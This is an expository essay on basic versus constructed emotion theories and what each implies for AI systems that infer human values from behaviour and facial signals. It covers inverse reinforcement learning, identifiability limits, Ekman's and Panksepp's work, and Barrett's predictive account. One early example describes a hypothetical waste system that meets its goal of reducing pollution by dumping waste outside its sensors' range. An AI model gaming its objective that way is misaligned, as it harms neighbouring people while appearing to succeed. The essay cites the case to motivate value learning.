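# Basic emotion theory, constructed emotion, and learning what people value

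## Why a theory of emotion matters for learning human values

According to van Heijst, Kret and Ploeger's *Basic Emotions or Constructed Emotions* (2023), the two theories of emotion that have received the most attention are basic emotion theory and the theory of constructed emotion. In basic emotion theory, humans inherit a small set of distinct emotions (most lists include happiness, sadness, fear, anger and disgust) because each one helped our ancestors respond to a common kind of threat. Each has its own function, bodily changes and outward signals, and more complex emotions build on these basic ones. In the theory of constructed emotion, the brain's main job is to regulate the body, and an emotion arises when the brain uses concepts learned from experience to make sense of the body's state and the surroundings. On this view, anger has no facial expression or bodily pattern of its own,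 and the category exists because people group a variety of events under one word.

The dispute is unresolved. Van Heijst and colleagues proposed reconciling the two theories by using basic emotion theory to explain emotion and constructionist theory to explain feeling. *The Theory of Constructed Emotion* rejects this division, arguing that it misrepresents the constructionist view.

The debate also matters for value learning in artificial intelligence, where a machine infers what people want or care about from evidence because nobody can write it all down in advance. Emotional reactions are part of that evidence, since people mostly wince, laugh, complain and slam doors over things that matter to them. How much a machine can conclude from a wince depends on how winces relate to emotions and how emotions relate to values, and the two camps disagree on both.

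### Learning values from choices

People tend to leave things out when they write a machine's goals by hand. Sarma, Safron and Hay (2018), in *Integrative Biological Simulation, Neuropsychology, and AI Safety*, imagine an autonomous waste-management system with the goal "reduce pollution" that dumps the waste in a neighbouring region, outside the range of its sensors. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that machines should instead learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, pursue a version of this in which the machine learns an explicit account of each person's values and how that person weighs them.

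The standard tool for learning what people value is inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each action in each situation, and the machine finds by trial and error the behaviour that collects the most reward over time. For chess the rule is easy to write: 1 for a win, −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw. Choosing a number for a half-cleaned table is much harder. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore starts with a person's behaviour and infers the rewards that would best explain it. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Rawat and Rust (2026) say the largest published real-world use they know of is in Google Maps. Its developers fitted a reward function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, to capture how travellers trade off traffic, distance, hills, safety and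 scenery. This improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

The usual calculation starts from a quantity Q(s,a), the total reward a person can expect from taking action a in situation s and choosing well from then on, with later rewards counting for less. Since people do not always take the best action, the model makes choice a matter of probability:

P(a | s) = exp(Q(s,a)/σ) ÷ Σ exp(Q(s,a′)/σ)

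The sum runs over all the actions a′ available to the person, and σ sets how noisy the choices are. With a small σ, the person nearly always takes the best action. The machine then searches for the reward function that makes the observed choices most probable.

### Why choices leave values uncertain

Many reward functions fit the same choices. The log of the ratio of two actions' probabilities is (Q(s,a) − Q(s,a′))/σ, so choices reveal how much better one action is than another, but not how good either is. Some of this ambiguity is harmless, since adding the same constant to every reward changes nobody's preferences. The rest matters because choices also depend on how patient a person is and what that person believes will happen next, and an observer usually knows neither. Someone who leaves papers all over a desk may like them there, believe that filing them would take all afternoon, or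 care little about next week. By Rawat and Rust's count, a toy world with ten situations and three actions has 321 unknown numbers, and a complete record of someone's choice probabilities fixes 20.

Another assumption is that people choose roughly well. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, consider a film recommender whose user is still finding out what she likes and samples several genres before settling on thrillers. They prove that if we know only that a learner's average shortfall shrinks towards zero, we can work out which action is best for her, but no method can guarantee recovering how much she values everything else. Behavioural research also suggests that people discount the future hyperbolically, meaning steeply over short delays and gently over long ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement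 Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, show that the behaviour of such people generally carries too little information to identify even the best course of action.

The most general result is a theorem by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns wants into actions, sensibly or foolishly. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R). For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner connects the two. Suppose a woman always sorts her papers into piles. Three explanations fit everything she will ever do: she wants piles and acts sensibly, she wants nothing and would sort papers whatever she wanted, or she hates piles and plans so badly that she makes them every time.

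Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity does not rule out the degenerate readings of a person's behavior. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the goals and the planner together, and the degenerate readings come out among the simplest. Reversing both the goals and the planner, so that someone who competently pursues a love of piles becomes someone who hates piles and plans incompetently, adds almost nothing to the length. They conclude that an observer needs "normative assumptions", which are assumptions about people's goals or planning that observation alone cannot supply. They grant that existing methods do well on well-specified problems. Route-finding is a fair example, since we can safely assume that drivers want to reach their destinations.

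Choices are also a slow way to communicate. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) points out that asking for a coffee every morning at eight is much easier than making one at eight several days in a row while a machine watches.

### What a scowl adds

A household robot tidying a study moves a stack of papers from the desk to a shelf, and the woman at the desk scowls. Her scowl gives the robot some evidence about what she wants before she makes any choice it could learn from, such as putting the papers back.

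People draw this kind of conclusion all the time. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, call it reverse appraisal. An appraisal is a person's evaluation of how an event relates to her goals, such as whether it helps or harms them and who caused it. If someone opens a gift and looks both surprised and happy, an observer can reason backwards from her expression and infer that she did not expect the gift and that she wanted it.

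But a scowl is behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to it too. Under perverse enough assumptions about the woman, her scowl is a sign of delight. The robot can infer a value from the scowl only by assuming something about how values give rise to emotions and how emotions show. A theory of emotion provides such assumptions, and researchers can test it.

A scowl is a facial configuration, meaning a pattern of facial muscle movements described without assuming what it expresses. Calling it "an angry face" assumes that it expresses anger. Anger is an emotion category, meaning a group of events, and the term leaves open what those events have in common. Affect is simpler than emotion, a general feeling with two dimensions: valence, how pleasant or unpleasant it is, and arousal, how activated or calm the person feels. Barrett, Adolphs and colleagues (2019) note in *Emotional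 Expressions Reconsidered*, a large review of research on faces, that affect is present in every waking moment, so the woman had some affect before the robot came in. The robot may need to know only that her valence dropped to decide whether to put the papers back. Whether she was angry, worried or embarrassed matters more when it tries to work out why it dropped.

Two further terms describe how good a signal is. Reliability is how often the signal appears when the emotion is present, such as how often the woman scowls when she is angry. Specificity is how rarely it appears when the emotion is absent. Barrett and colleagues follow a convention in which rates of 70 to 90 per cent count as strong evidence for a link between a configuration and an emotion, 40 to 69 per cent as moderate, and 20 to 39 per cent as weak. Specificity is easy to overlook, but people also scowl when they are confused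 or concentrating, and the woman may have been scowling at a difficult contract before the robot touched anything.

Both rates measure how often a facial expression occurs given an emotional state, but the robot has to infer the emotion from the face, which Barrett and colleagues call reverse inference. To do this, it also needs to know how common anger is in situations like this one. A scowl from someone who is rarely angry is more likely to be a sign of concentration.

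### From a signal to a value

One relation puts these pieces together:

P(V | S, c) ∝ P(V) × Σ_E [ P(S | E, c) × P(E | V, c) ]

V is a value the person might hold, such as wanting her papers left where she put them. S is the signal, here the scowl. The context c includes the event and whatever else the robot knows about the situation, and E ranges over the emotions she might be having, including none. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to", so we calculate the right-hand side for each candidate value and scale the results to add up to one.

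- P(V) is what people are likely to value, before anyone has seen the reaction.
- P(E | V, c) is how values and events produce emotions: how likely she is to be angry, say, if she wants her papers left alone and a robot moves them.
- P(S | E, c) is how emotions show: how likely she is to scowl if she is angry, in this room and in this company.

The calculation sums over the possible emotions, weighting each by its probability, because nobody observes the emotion directly. Suppose the robot is comparing two hypotheses, that she wants the papers left alone and that she does not mind. She is much more likely to be angry if the first is true, so a scowl is evidence for it. But if she scowls as readily over a contract as in anger, the scowl is about equally likely under both hypotheses, and the robot learns almost nothing from it.

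Mathematically, this is Bayes' rule plus two simplifications. The first is that the context alone carries no information about the person's values. The second is that values affect the signal only through emotion, which matches the causal model in Ong and colleagues, where desires, beliefs and the outcome of an event lead to an emotion, and the emotion leads to expressions and actions. Neither simplification is quite true. A woman who values courtesy highly may keep her face still in front of guests, in which case a value has shaped the signal directly. Beliefs also matter. If she thinks the robot is about to throw the papers away, her scowl is weak evidence of how she feels about shelves, and a fuller model would have to infer that belief along with the value.

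Basic emotion theorists and constructionists disagree about the form of every term, most visibly P(S | E, c). Hardly anyone now holds that all instances of anger look alike. Basic emotion theorists hold that expressions vary around a prototype, and they attribute larger departures to separate processes, such as social rules about what one may show. If a parent looks happily at brussels sprouts, to borrow an example from *Interactions between faces and visual context in emotion perception*, a child can conclude that the parent likes them. Constructionists hold that the variation is part of the emotion. An angry person may scowl, smile or go blank, depending on what would serve in the situation, so constructionists use c to explain much of what basic emotion theorists explain with the prototype.

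In *Faking It Isn't Making It*, Dawel, Krumhuber and Palermo (2025) criticize researchers for conflating what faces people make with how observers respond to faces. P(S | E, c) concerns the faces people make, so an experiment in which volunteers label photographs of actors does not measure it.

P(E | V, c) raises a similar problem. If emotions are inherited responses to certain kinds of event, this term should be much the same in everyone, with some variation by culture. If people build emotions out of learned concepts, the term will differ with a person's upbringing and language, and so may the list of emotions to sum over. The most detailed models of the term do not settle which view is right. *Emotion prediction as computation over a generative theory of mind* (Houlihan, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2023) models a television game in which two players each secretly choose to split or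 steal a pot of money. The model infers a player's preferences and beliefs from the choice, computes how the outcome compares with them, and uses the result to predict 20 emotions. Its predictions matched those of human observers, but only once it included social preferences, such as wanting a fair outcome or a good reputation, alongside money. However, the model captures what observers expect players to feel, and Houlihan and colleagues did not set out to test whether the players felt it.

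As for P(V), the question is how much of what people value comes with being human and how much with a particular life.

### The "linchpin" argument

That last question first brought the emotion dispute into the discussion of AI safety. In *AI Safety and Reproducibility*, Sarma, Hay and Safron (2017) worried that many findings in psychology had failed to replicate, and that designers of AI systems might rely on similar findings. They called for an effort to check the research behind human values, starting with "linchpin" results, which would shift confidence in a whole body of work. They also wanted to identify the linchpin controversies most worth resolving. They first suggested looking at research on the nature of emotions, where positions ranged from inherited programs to construction through social inference. Other candidates in their short commentary included research on meditation and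 models of how an infant's long dependence on its carers shapes the mind.

In their 2018 paper, Sarma and colleagues start from Russell's proposal that a machine should begin uncertain about human values and learn them as it goes. The more accurate its initial probability distribution over those values, the prior P(V), the fewer examples it needs. If the machine is already acting in the world, fewer examples also means fewer mistakes that affect people. A robot that starts out expecting people to dislike having their documents handled may need only one scowl to learn this, while a robot without that expectation may need ten. They also suggest that human values may rest on emotions. If humans share those emotions with other mammals, as the neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp held of his seven emotional systems, part of the prior could come from biology.

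The statistical half of this argument is sound, but a confident but mistaken starting picture is worse than a vague one, because the machine needs extra evidence to correct it. That is a good reason to check the research first. The step from innateness to a better starting picture is weaker. To set P(V), a machine needs an estimate of how common a value is, which it can get from surveys or from observing people, whether the value is innate or learned. Barrett and colleagues similarly define "universal" as shared by all humans and treat whether something is innate or learned as a separate question. Innateness would matter most in a society the machine has no data on or a situation nobody has met before, because an innate value should still hold there and a learned one might not.

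## Basic emotion theory in its strongest form

The scientific case for innate emotions begins with Charles Darwin. For *The Expression of the Emotions in Man and Animals* (1872), he sent 16 questions to Englishmen living or travelling in eight parts of the world, and he concluded from their answers that people everywhere express the same states of mind in much the same way. In *Facial Expressions* (1999), the psychologist Paul Ekman accepts this conclusion but criticizes Darwin's method. He says Darwin asked too few people, relied on Englishmen instead of locals, and often asked questions that suggested the answer he wanted, such as whether astonished people open their eyes and mouths wide and raise their eyebrows.

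In 1962 the psychologist Silvan Tomkins built on Darwin's observations and proposed eight inherited emotions, which he called affect programs: surprise, interest, joy, rage, fear, disgust, shame and anguish. Colombetti (2009) notes in *From Affect Programs to Dynamical Discrete Emotions* that Tomkins said little about how such a program would work. In 1980 Ekman, whom Tomkins advised, defined an affect program as a mechanism that stores an emotion's pattern of responses and directs them once something triggers it. He presumed that the first, fast changes in the face, voice, muscles and nervous system are mostly inherited, though experience also influences them somewhat.

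Ekman originally believed that a scale from pleasant to unpleasant could capture the differences between emotions, and that people learn from their culture what facial expressions mean. He changed his mind after studying how people in different societies, including the isolated Fore of New Guinea, match faces to emotions.

### Ekman's criteria

The fullest statement of his position is Ekman (1992), in *An Argument for Basic Emotions*, which he describes as more of a research agenda than a theory. He uses "basic" to make two claims. One is that emotions such as fear and anger are separate states, not points on a few common scales. The other is that evolution shaped them to deal with "fundamental life-tasks", such as facing a danger or losing someone important. A person could accept the first claim and reject the second, by arguing that culture creates the separate emotions. Ekman proposes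 nine characteristics of a basic emotion:

1. It has a distinctive signal that is the same everywhere, usually in the face but possibly in the voice or in movement.
2. Other primates show something comparable.
3. It has its own pattern of activity in the body and brain.
4. The events that set it off have something in common in every culture.
5. Its responses hang together, so that face and body change in step.
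6. It can begin within a fraction of a second.
7. It usually lasts for seconds.
8. An automatic appraisal can set it off.
9. It comes unbidden, in that people cannot simply choose to have it.

The signal, the physiology and the triggering events distinguish one emotion from another. The remaining characteristics help separate emotions from moods, which last for hours or days, and from long-lasting attitudes such as love and hatred. Ekman thought that anger, fear, sadness, enjoyment, disgust and surprise would have all nine characteristics, though he was less certain about some of these, including surprise. He thought that contempt, shame, guilt, embarrassment and awe might also have all nine.

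The list has grown since. *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience* (Celeghin, Diano and colleagues, 2017) reports a later version with eleven items, including distinctive thoughts and a distinctive feeling, and *What is Meant by Calling Emotions Basic* (2011) puts the number at twelve or more. A long list is a weakness if a theorist can drop any item that fails, and Ekman declined to make any one of the nine the hallmark of an emotion. He did not even require a distinctive bodily pattern, because he had found none for enjoyment or surprise. But he did insist on distinctive patterns of brain activity, the commitment that would have been hardest for him to give up. He argued that the face, memory and expectations could not change together in a way peculiar to fear unless some pattern of brain activity peculiar to fear organized them.

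### One episode of fear

Suppose a woman steps off a kerb and a van swings round the corner towards her. The trigger is the sight of the van growing rapidly in her field of view. Ekman thought most triggers need a good deal of learning before they set off an emotion, but that an object rushing straight at someone and a sudden loss of support were probably exceptions.

Her brain then appraises the event before she is aware of it. This automatic appraisal has to determine whether the event matters and which emotion it calls for. Ekman inferred that such a mechanism must exist because emotional responses sometimes start too soon after an event for deliberate judgement to come first.

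The appraisal sets off the affect program for fear, which starts several changes at once. Blood flows to the large muscles she would use to run, whereas in anger it flows to the hands. Ekman and the psychologist Robert Levenson found different patterns of activity for fear, anger and disgust in the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate and sweating. They found the patterns again among the Minangkabau, a matrilineal Muslim society in Western Sumatra. The wider evidence is less consistent. Van Heijst and colleagues report that researchers have found no specific pattern for a category as broad as anger, but have found some for narrower types, such as anger that makes a person withdraw.

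The woman might freeze instead of running. Ekman counted this as fear too, since her body could still be ready to run if freezing did not work. Meanwhile her face changes, perhaps within milliseconds, and a passer-by who sees it can guess that something dangerous has happened and that she is about to jump back. She also feels afraid, and part of that feeling presumably comes from sensing the changes in her own body. Ekman left feelings off his 1992 list because too little was known about how they relate to the other parts of an emotion.

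The van passes and the fear is over in seconds, though some bodily changes last longer. This would explain why people sometimes say after a near miss that they are no longer afraid but feel as if they were. When volunteers told Ekman that they had felt an emotion for 15 or 20 minutes, his videotapes showed a series of separate expressions. He thought they had felt several short emotions and added them together in memory. He had no physiological recordings from those sessions, so he could not check whether the bodily changes also came in bursts.

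Fear can also develop slowly. A doctor tells a patient that more tests are needed to confirm a terminal illness, and the patient consciously works out what this means. Ekman called this extended appraisal. There is nothing to run from, and he left open whether the patient's body prepares to run anyway. He observed that in modern life emotions often follow words and complicated events, and that upbringing and culture can make people differ more when appraisal is slow. A machine that learns from conversation and text would mostly learn about these slower emotions, which, according to the theory, can vary more from person to person.

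### Emotion families and display rules

Ekman and his colleague Wallace Friesen described more than 60 expressions of anger, though critics often claim that basic emotion theory predicts all angry people will look alike. In all of these expressions, the brows come down and together, the upper eyelids rise and the lips tighten. Other movements vary. For instance, the lips may press together or open in a square. Ekman suggested that the differences reflect what provoked the anger, whether the person is controlling it and whether it is genuine.

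Ekman called such a group an emotion family, made up of a theme and its variations. Evolution supplies most of the theme, and learning supplies most of the variations. He held that the theme is present in every instance of the emotion, which makes it stricter than an ordinary prototype, a best example that other members of a category more or less resemble. He also did not accept that the families have fuzzy edges.

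Triggers have themes as well. Every culture has foods that disgust people, but a delicacy in one culture may disgust people in another. Similarly, Ekman expected insults and frustrations to cause anger everywhere, but he expected what counts as an insult to vary by place and person. If he is right, the household robot from the previous section could assume from the start that a scowling woman may feel thwarted or slighted, but it would still have to learn that moving her papers thwarts her.

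Later supporters loosened the link between emotion and expression. Keltner and Cordaro (2015), in *Understanding Multimodal Emotional Expressions*, treat the link as probabilistic and include the voice, posture, gaze and touch. In one early study, most embarrassed people looked down, lowered their heads and smiled awkwardly, but only some touched their faces or shrugged. Cordaro also asked people in China, India, Japan, Korea and the United States to express the emotions in 22 situations without words. For every emotion, some behaviours appeared in all five groups and others in only one. Awe, for example, was shown in all five with widened eyes, a smile and a raised head. Because the participants were acting on request, this is better evidence of shared ideas about how to show awe than of what people do when they feel it.

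Emotion families explain why angry people differ in how they look. People may also be angry without looking angry at all, because as they grow up they learn display rules about who may show which emotion, to whom and when. In *Are facial expressions universal or culturally specific?*, Ekman recalls that he coined the term to explain why so many capable anthropologists, including Margaret Mead, had concluded that expressions differ by culture. A display rule may call for hiding an expression, toning it down, exaggerating it or covering it with another. *Cultural Display Rules* gives the example that people may exaggerate their sadness at a funeral and tone it down at a wedding.

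In the best-known test, students in Tokyo and California watched films of surgery and accidents while a hidden camera recorded their faces. Ekman reports that when they watched alone, the two groups made nearly the same facial movements at the same moments. When a scientist in a white coat sat with them, the Japanese students smiled more than the Americans and showed less negative emotion. The researchers had expected this because they believed Japanese custom put more weight on hiding distress from someone in authority.

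The psychologist Alan Fridlund objected that nobody had shown that the two groups felt the same emotions, because the researchers never published what the students reported feeling. Ekman answered that display rules would have distorted those reports too, and that earlier research had found the same bodily reactions to the films in both countries. That is a fair reply, but similar bodily reactions could accompany different emotions. Fridlund also pointed out that the groups had behaved alike in an interview with someone in a white coat. Ekman replied that the interview had not upset anyone enough to leave much to hide. He may be right, but his reply shows how easily the idea of display rules can be stretched. Display rules make the theory more accurate when researchers state them before looking at the faces, but a rule added afterwards can excuse any expression that fails to appear.

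### Panksepp's seven systems

Panksepp reached a version of basic emotion theory by another route. He looked for circuits deep in the mammalian brain, below the cortex, and identified them by what animals do when those circuits are active, including when researchers stimulate them electrically. Sarma and Hay (2016), in *Mammalian Value Systems*, take up the list of seven that he drew up with the psychotherapist Lucy Biven. Panksepp wrote the names in capitals to keep the circuits apart from the everyday words:

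- SEEKING drives an animal to explore and to pursue things it needs, such as food.
- RAGE drives it to attack when something restrains or frustrates it.
- FEAR makes it freeze or flee.
- LUST governs sexual desire and mating.
- CARE governs the nurturing of young.
- PANIC/GRIEF produces distress at separation, as when a lost infant cries.
- PLAY produces rough-and-tumble and other social play.

Little of the evidence for this list comes from facial expressions. Part of the evidence for PLAY is that rats give high-pitched calls when a researcher tickles them. Van Heijst and colleagues note that the same calls occur naturally in play and become rarer under stress. For PANIC/GRIEF, researchers can provoke separation cries by stimulating areas below the cortex, and certain drugs soothe or worsen the distress.

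The two lists agree on fear and anger, and sadness has a rough counterpart in PANIC/GRIEF. Disgust and surprise are on Ekman's list but not on Panksepp's, while SEEKING, LUST, CARE and PLAY have no equivalent among Ekman's six. The two men also disagreed about grief. Ekman called it an "emotional plot" rather than a basic emotion, meaning a story in which someone has died and the survivor may feel sadness, fear and anger by turns. Panksepp thought the pain of separation was as elementary as fear. He also thought that these circuits generate raw feelings in other mammals as well as in humans, whereas Ekman had set feelings aside.

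So evidence against one version may not count against the other. Ekman regarded research on facial expressions as the strongest evidence that emotions are distinct. If angry people turned out to scowl no more often than anyone else, he would lose that evidence, but Panksepp's case would hardly be weakened. Similarly, a FEAR circuit in rats is not evidence about whether frightened people share a facial expression. Panksepp's list is also closer to a list of wants than Ekman's. CARE and SEEKING describe what an animal is inclined to pursue, so they bear on P(V), the machine's starting estimate of what people value. Ekman's emotions are mostly reactions to events, so they bear on how values lead to emotions and emotions to expressions.

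### The evolutionary argument

Both versions rest on the same reasoning. Our ancestors repeatedly faced problems such as predators, rivals, spoiled food and separation from a parent. A good response to a predator requires the eyes, muscles, blood vessels and attention to change quickly and together. Animals with a mechanism that produced the whole response when it was needed survived more often and left more offspring, so the mechanism spread.

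If this is right, emotions should sometimes fit the past better than the present. The evolutionary psychologists John Tooby and Leda Cosmides, whom Ekman quotes, argue that emotions lead us to act as though our ancestors' conditions still held. Learning should show traces of those conditions too. Monkeys learn to fear snakes after only limited exposure, and that fear is very hard to remove. In experiments that Ekman describes, people learned to associate an angry face with something unpleasant more readily than they did a happy face. There are also signs of common ancestry. Van Heijst and colleagues report that human infants and 11 other primate species make similar faces at sweet and bitter tastes, and that human fear faces, smiles and laughter have likely counterparts in great apes. Nobody has yet found clear facial expressions of anger, surprise or sadness in those apes.

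This is good evidence that inheritance shapes emotional life, but weaker evidence for separate programs, because a bias towards learning that snakes are dangerous is much less than a stored set of instructions for fear.

Experiences that all humans share could also produce universal expressions. The psychologist Floyd Allport suggested in 1924 that disgust begins with the movements any baby makes to get bad food out of its mouth, and that everyone comes to associate those movements with other offensive things. Ekman later proposed a similar origin for the raised eyebrows of surprise, which let in more light and widen the view. He found it much harder to explain smiles and sad faces this way. He suggested checking whether people blind from birth raise their brows in surprise, since they cannot have copied the movement from other faces. As of 1992, nobody had decisive data.

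Colombetti argues that emotions could be distinct without any stored program. An audience can start clapping in time without a conductor because each person adjusts to the others. Similarly, processes in the brain and body could influence one another until they settle into a recognizable pattern of fear, which would also explain why the pattern varies with the situation. Colombetti concedes that this approach has not yet produced detailed quantitative models of particular emotions. But Ekman did not think the affect program was essential either, and in 1992 he was weighing it against a neural network model.

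The constructionist alternative also fits the evolutionary argument. On that view, a single flexible system regulates the body and prepares whatever action suits the situation, so it would also coordinate the eyes, muscles and blood vessels. Van Heijst and colleagues conclude that the two theories largely agree on what emotions are for. Natural selection favours a coordinated response to a predator, however the brain produces it. The argument supports separate programs only if a general-purpose system would be too slow or would have to learn from fatal mistakes, which is plausible for predators and falling but much less so for embarrassment.

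There is also no reason to expect natural selection to have produced one program for each English emotion word. Escaping a leopard and placating an angry superior are different problems, though we call both reactions fear. Scarantino and Griffiths (2011), in *Don't Give Up on Basic Emotions*, argue that only some forms of fear and anger are basic in the biological sense. I expect the theory is hardest to refute when it claims there are a few inherited programs for urgent and ancient problems, each perhaps narrower than the word we use for it.

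### What would count against the theory

Brain imaging could refute basic emotion theory by showing that no pattern of activity across brain regions distinguishes fear from other emotions. Failing to find a single "fear centre" would not be enough. Celeghin and colleagues defend basic emotions while accepting that one region can serve several functions, depending on which other regions are active with it. If fear does have a distinct pattern, a computer that has learned it from some volunteers should be able to recognize fear in new volunteers, whether a film, a memory or a spider caused it. The theory would be hard to defend if the patterns depended mainly on how the experimenters provoked the emotion, or if each study found a different one.

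Brain damage provides a test of whether a circuit causes an emotion. If a circuit runs the fear program, damage to it should reduce fear more than anger or disgust, and should reduce the bodily reaction and the urge to escape together. A patient who could no longer recognize frightened faces but still felt and acted afraid would be poor evidence for such a circuit, as would damage that dulled every emotion equally. Panksepp's version also predicts that stimulating the same circuit will produce the same kind of organized behaviour in different mammals.

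The fairest test of the theory's predictions about faces involves people who feel a strong emotion and have no reason to hide it. Ekman predicted that their expressions and bodily changes would occur together. If every instance of anger contains the theme, most angry people in these conditions should show it. Reliability would then be 70 per cent or more, which Barrett and colleagues count as strong. Keltner and Cordaro's looser version could allow a lower figure, but the expression would still have to be clearly more common in anger than in concentration or confusion.

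The cross-cultural prediction can be tested more or less strictly. Ekman wrote that it would count against universality if most people in one country saw anger in a face where most people in another saw fear. This test is lenient because a theory could pass it with only modest agreement, and it covers how people read faces rather than what their faces do. Ekman's account of emotion families also predicts that people from different cultures should agree more about the theme of an expression than about its variations. This prediction is stricter, and it was untested when he proposed it in 1992. The theory would fail more plainly if researchers found a society whose members, even in private, responded to danger or the loss of a loved one with none of the supposedly universal reactions.

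## The theory of constructed emotion in its strongest form

Ekman held that every case of an emotion contains the same theme. Constructionists doubt that fear has one. Russell (2003), in *Core Affect and the Psychological Construction of Emotion*, borrows William James's example of someone who meets a bear in the woods. Russell's version of this person, Alice, yells, freezes and runs. She also freezes when she is afraid of falling, but she squashes a spider that frightens her even though she knows it is harmless. When she fears missing a flight she speeds to the airport, when she fears a fall in share prices she buys bonds, and when she fears that her child is ill she phones the doctor. The film *Aliens* frightened her too, and she would pay to see it again. Russell asks what, apart from the word "fear", these events share with each other but not with events that are not fear.

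A basic emotion theorist could reply that only the bear and the fall involve the inherited program, and that English speakers have stretched the word "fear" to cover the rest. Russell stopped treating "fear" as a scientific term. He kept it as an everyday concept that psychologists have to explain, and looked for simpler parts that could make up all of these events.

### Core affect

The first of those parts is core affect, a state of the brain and body that a person can notice as a simple feeling. It blends valence, which runs from agony to ecstasy, with arousal, which runs from sleep to frenzied excitement, so a single point on a map with those two axes can represent it at any moment. Russell compares it to feeling hot or cold. People can always check how warm they feel, even without knowing the word "temperature" or what is heating them. Core affect is also not about anything, so although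 Alice's fear is about the bear, her core affect is just unpleasant and agitated.

People are mostly unaware of what changes their core affect. Hormones, the time of day, immune activity and a week of small stresses at work contribute, and sounds too low to hear may too. When core affect changes sharply, people look for a cause. They usually settle on one quickly and automatically, and they are sometimes wrong. Russell cites research in which subliminal stimulation produced the same core affect in different circumstances, and some people experienced it as a mood while others experienced it as liking for a drink.

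In Russell's account, Alice's encounter with the bear consists of a change in core affect, her attribution of that change to the bear, and any bodily changes and movements. The episode counts as fear if it is close enough to her idea of a typical case of fear. There is no separate fear that causes these components. *Moving on from the Basic Emotion Theory of Facial Expressions* (Russell, 2015) compares everyday emotion categories to constellations, which ancient astronomers saw in stars that had no real connection with one another.

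The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett, who led the 2019 review of research on faces, began close to this position. Her first theory, published in 2006, held that people turn affect into emotion by categorizing it. She has since changed her mind about the order of events. Barrett and Lida write in *Constructionist Approaches to Emotion in Psychology and Related Fields* that valence and arousal are summaries the brain computes while making sense of a situation, not raw materials that a concept later shapes into fear. The newer theory therefore needs an account of how the brain makes sense of a situation.

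### Running a body by prediction

Constructionists think that brains evolved mainly to manage the body's energy. Moving, growing and reproducing all use energy, and an animal that waits for a shortage before responding wastes some of it and risks running out. In allostasis, the brain instead predicts the body's needs and prepares to meet them. Lindquist (2026), in *Emotions Are Folk Concepts in a Predicting Brain*, gives the example of standing up. The brain raises blood pressure beforehand, so that it still gets enough oxygen when gravity pulls blood towards the legs. It also prompts people to drink well before they are dangerously short of water.

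To do this, the brain has to keep track of the body's condition through interoception. The signals are ambiguous. A tight chest could come from climbing stairs, an infection or bad news, and the brain has access only to the tightness. In Barrett and Simmons's (2015) Bayesian account, the brain starts with expectations drawn from past experience and uses incoming signals to narrow them down to a best guess about the cause. A mismatch between the signals and the expectations is a prediction error, which the brain can learn from.

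Lindquist suggests that this process produces affect. On this view, a person feels good when the brain's model fits the situation and bad when it fits poorly and leaves a lot of uncertainty. Arousal comes from the bodily changes and movements that the brain is preparing, and from the chemical signals involved in learning from errors. The proposal about feeling good or bad is more speculative, since people can feel bad when they are quite certain that something awful is about to happen. There is better evidence that the state of the body affects emotion. Lindquist cites one study in which hungry people felt worse after a frustrating experience, and another in which people felt less bad after a stressful speech if they had taken propranolol, a drug that blocks some effects of adrenaline. Ekman could accept both results, because he also thought that feeling afraid depends partly on sensing the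 body.

Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, objects that Barrett gives too much weight to interoception and does not build her theory on reward and punishment. In Rolls's theory, an emotion is a state produced by something rewarding or punishing, and it gives the animal a goal to act on. This objection matters for value learning because what people find rewarding is better evidence of what they want than their heart rate is. Barrett and Lida do include goals, value and reward among the things a brain computes when it constructs an emotion. But they explain these by how they help regulate the body, whereas Rolls starts with reward and punishment.

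### One racing heart, two emotions

Suppose a man is walking along a mountain path that narrows to a ledge. His brain is already predicting what he will need over the next few seconds, drawing on similar past events, such as a slip on wet stairs, a parent shouting at him to get back from a balcony, and films about climbers. From these it assembles a concept for the present situation, which Barrett and Lida call an ad hoc category, a grouping made for a purpose. Someone baking a pie groups Granny Smith apples with Cortlands, but someone who wants target practice groups any apples lying in the yard. The man's brain similarly groups events by what they required of him, even if they looked and felt different.

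The concept includes a plan to stop, lean towards the rock and shift his weight back. That plan will take energy, so his brain speeds up his heart. His brain also predicts how all this will feel, including the thudding in his chest, and then compares the prediction with signals from his senses. If they match, the prediction becomes his experience, and he feels afraid of the drop. If he notices a solid handrail, the prediction partly fails, and another concept may fit better.

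That evening he is at a concert when the lights go down. His heart speeds up by the same amount, but now his brain is drawing on earlier concerts and preparing him to jump and shout, and he feels excited. A little arithmetic shows why the heartbeat cannot settle which emotion he has. Write k for a concept, s for his sensations and c for the situation:

P(k | s, c) ∝ P(s | k, c) × P(k | c)

Suppose a racing heart has a probability of 0.8 under both fear and excitement. If his past makes fear nine times as likely as excitement on a ledge, fear is still nine times as likely after his heart starts to race, because the two 0.8s cancel out. At the concert, his past makes excitement more likely, and his racing heart doesn't change that either. A professional climber, with a different past, might feel excited on the same ledge.

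The formula leaves out that the concept also helps to cause the heartbeat. The theory therefore does not say that the heart races first and the man then looks for a label. Barrett and Lida put preparation for action before experience. They also reject Ekman's claim that an appraisal of danger sets off the emotion. In their view, "this is dangerous" describes how the man experiences the ledge, and that experience arises along with the fear.

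### Population thinking

If concepts work this way, instances of anger don't have to look alike. Barrett and Lida list several goals an angry person may have, such as removing an obstacle, punishing someone, winning a contest, belonging to a group or seeming too powerful to attack. Depending on the goal and the circumstances, the person might shout, cry, freeze or laugh, and the anger might even be pleasant. They suggest that each person has something like a vocabulary of angers, which may differ from other people's.

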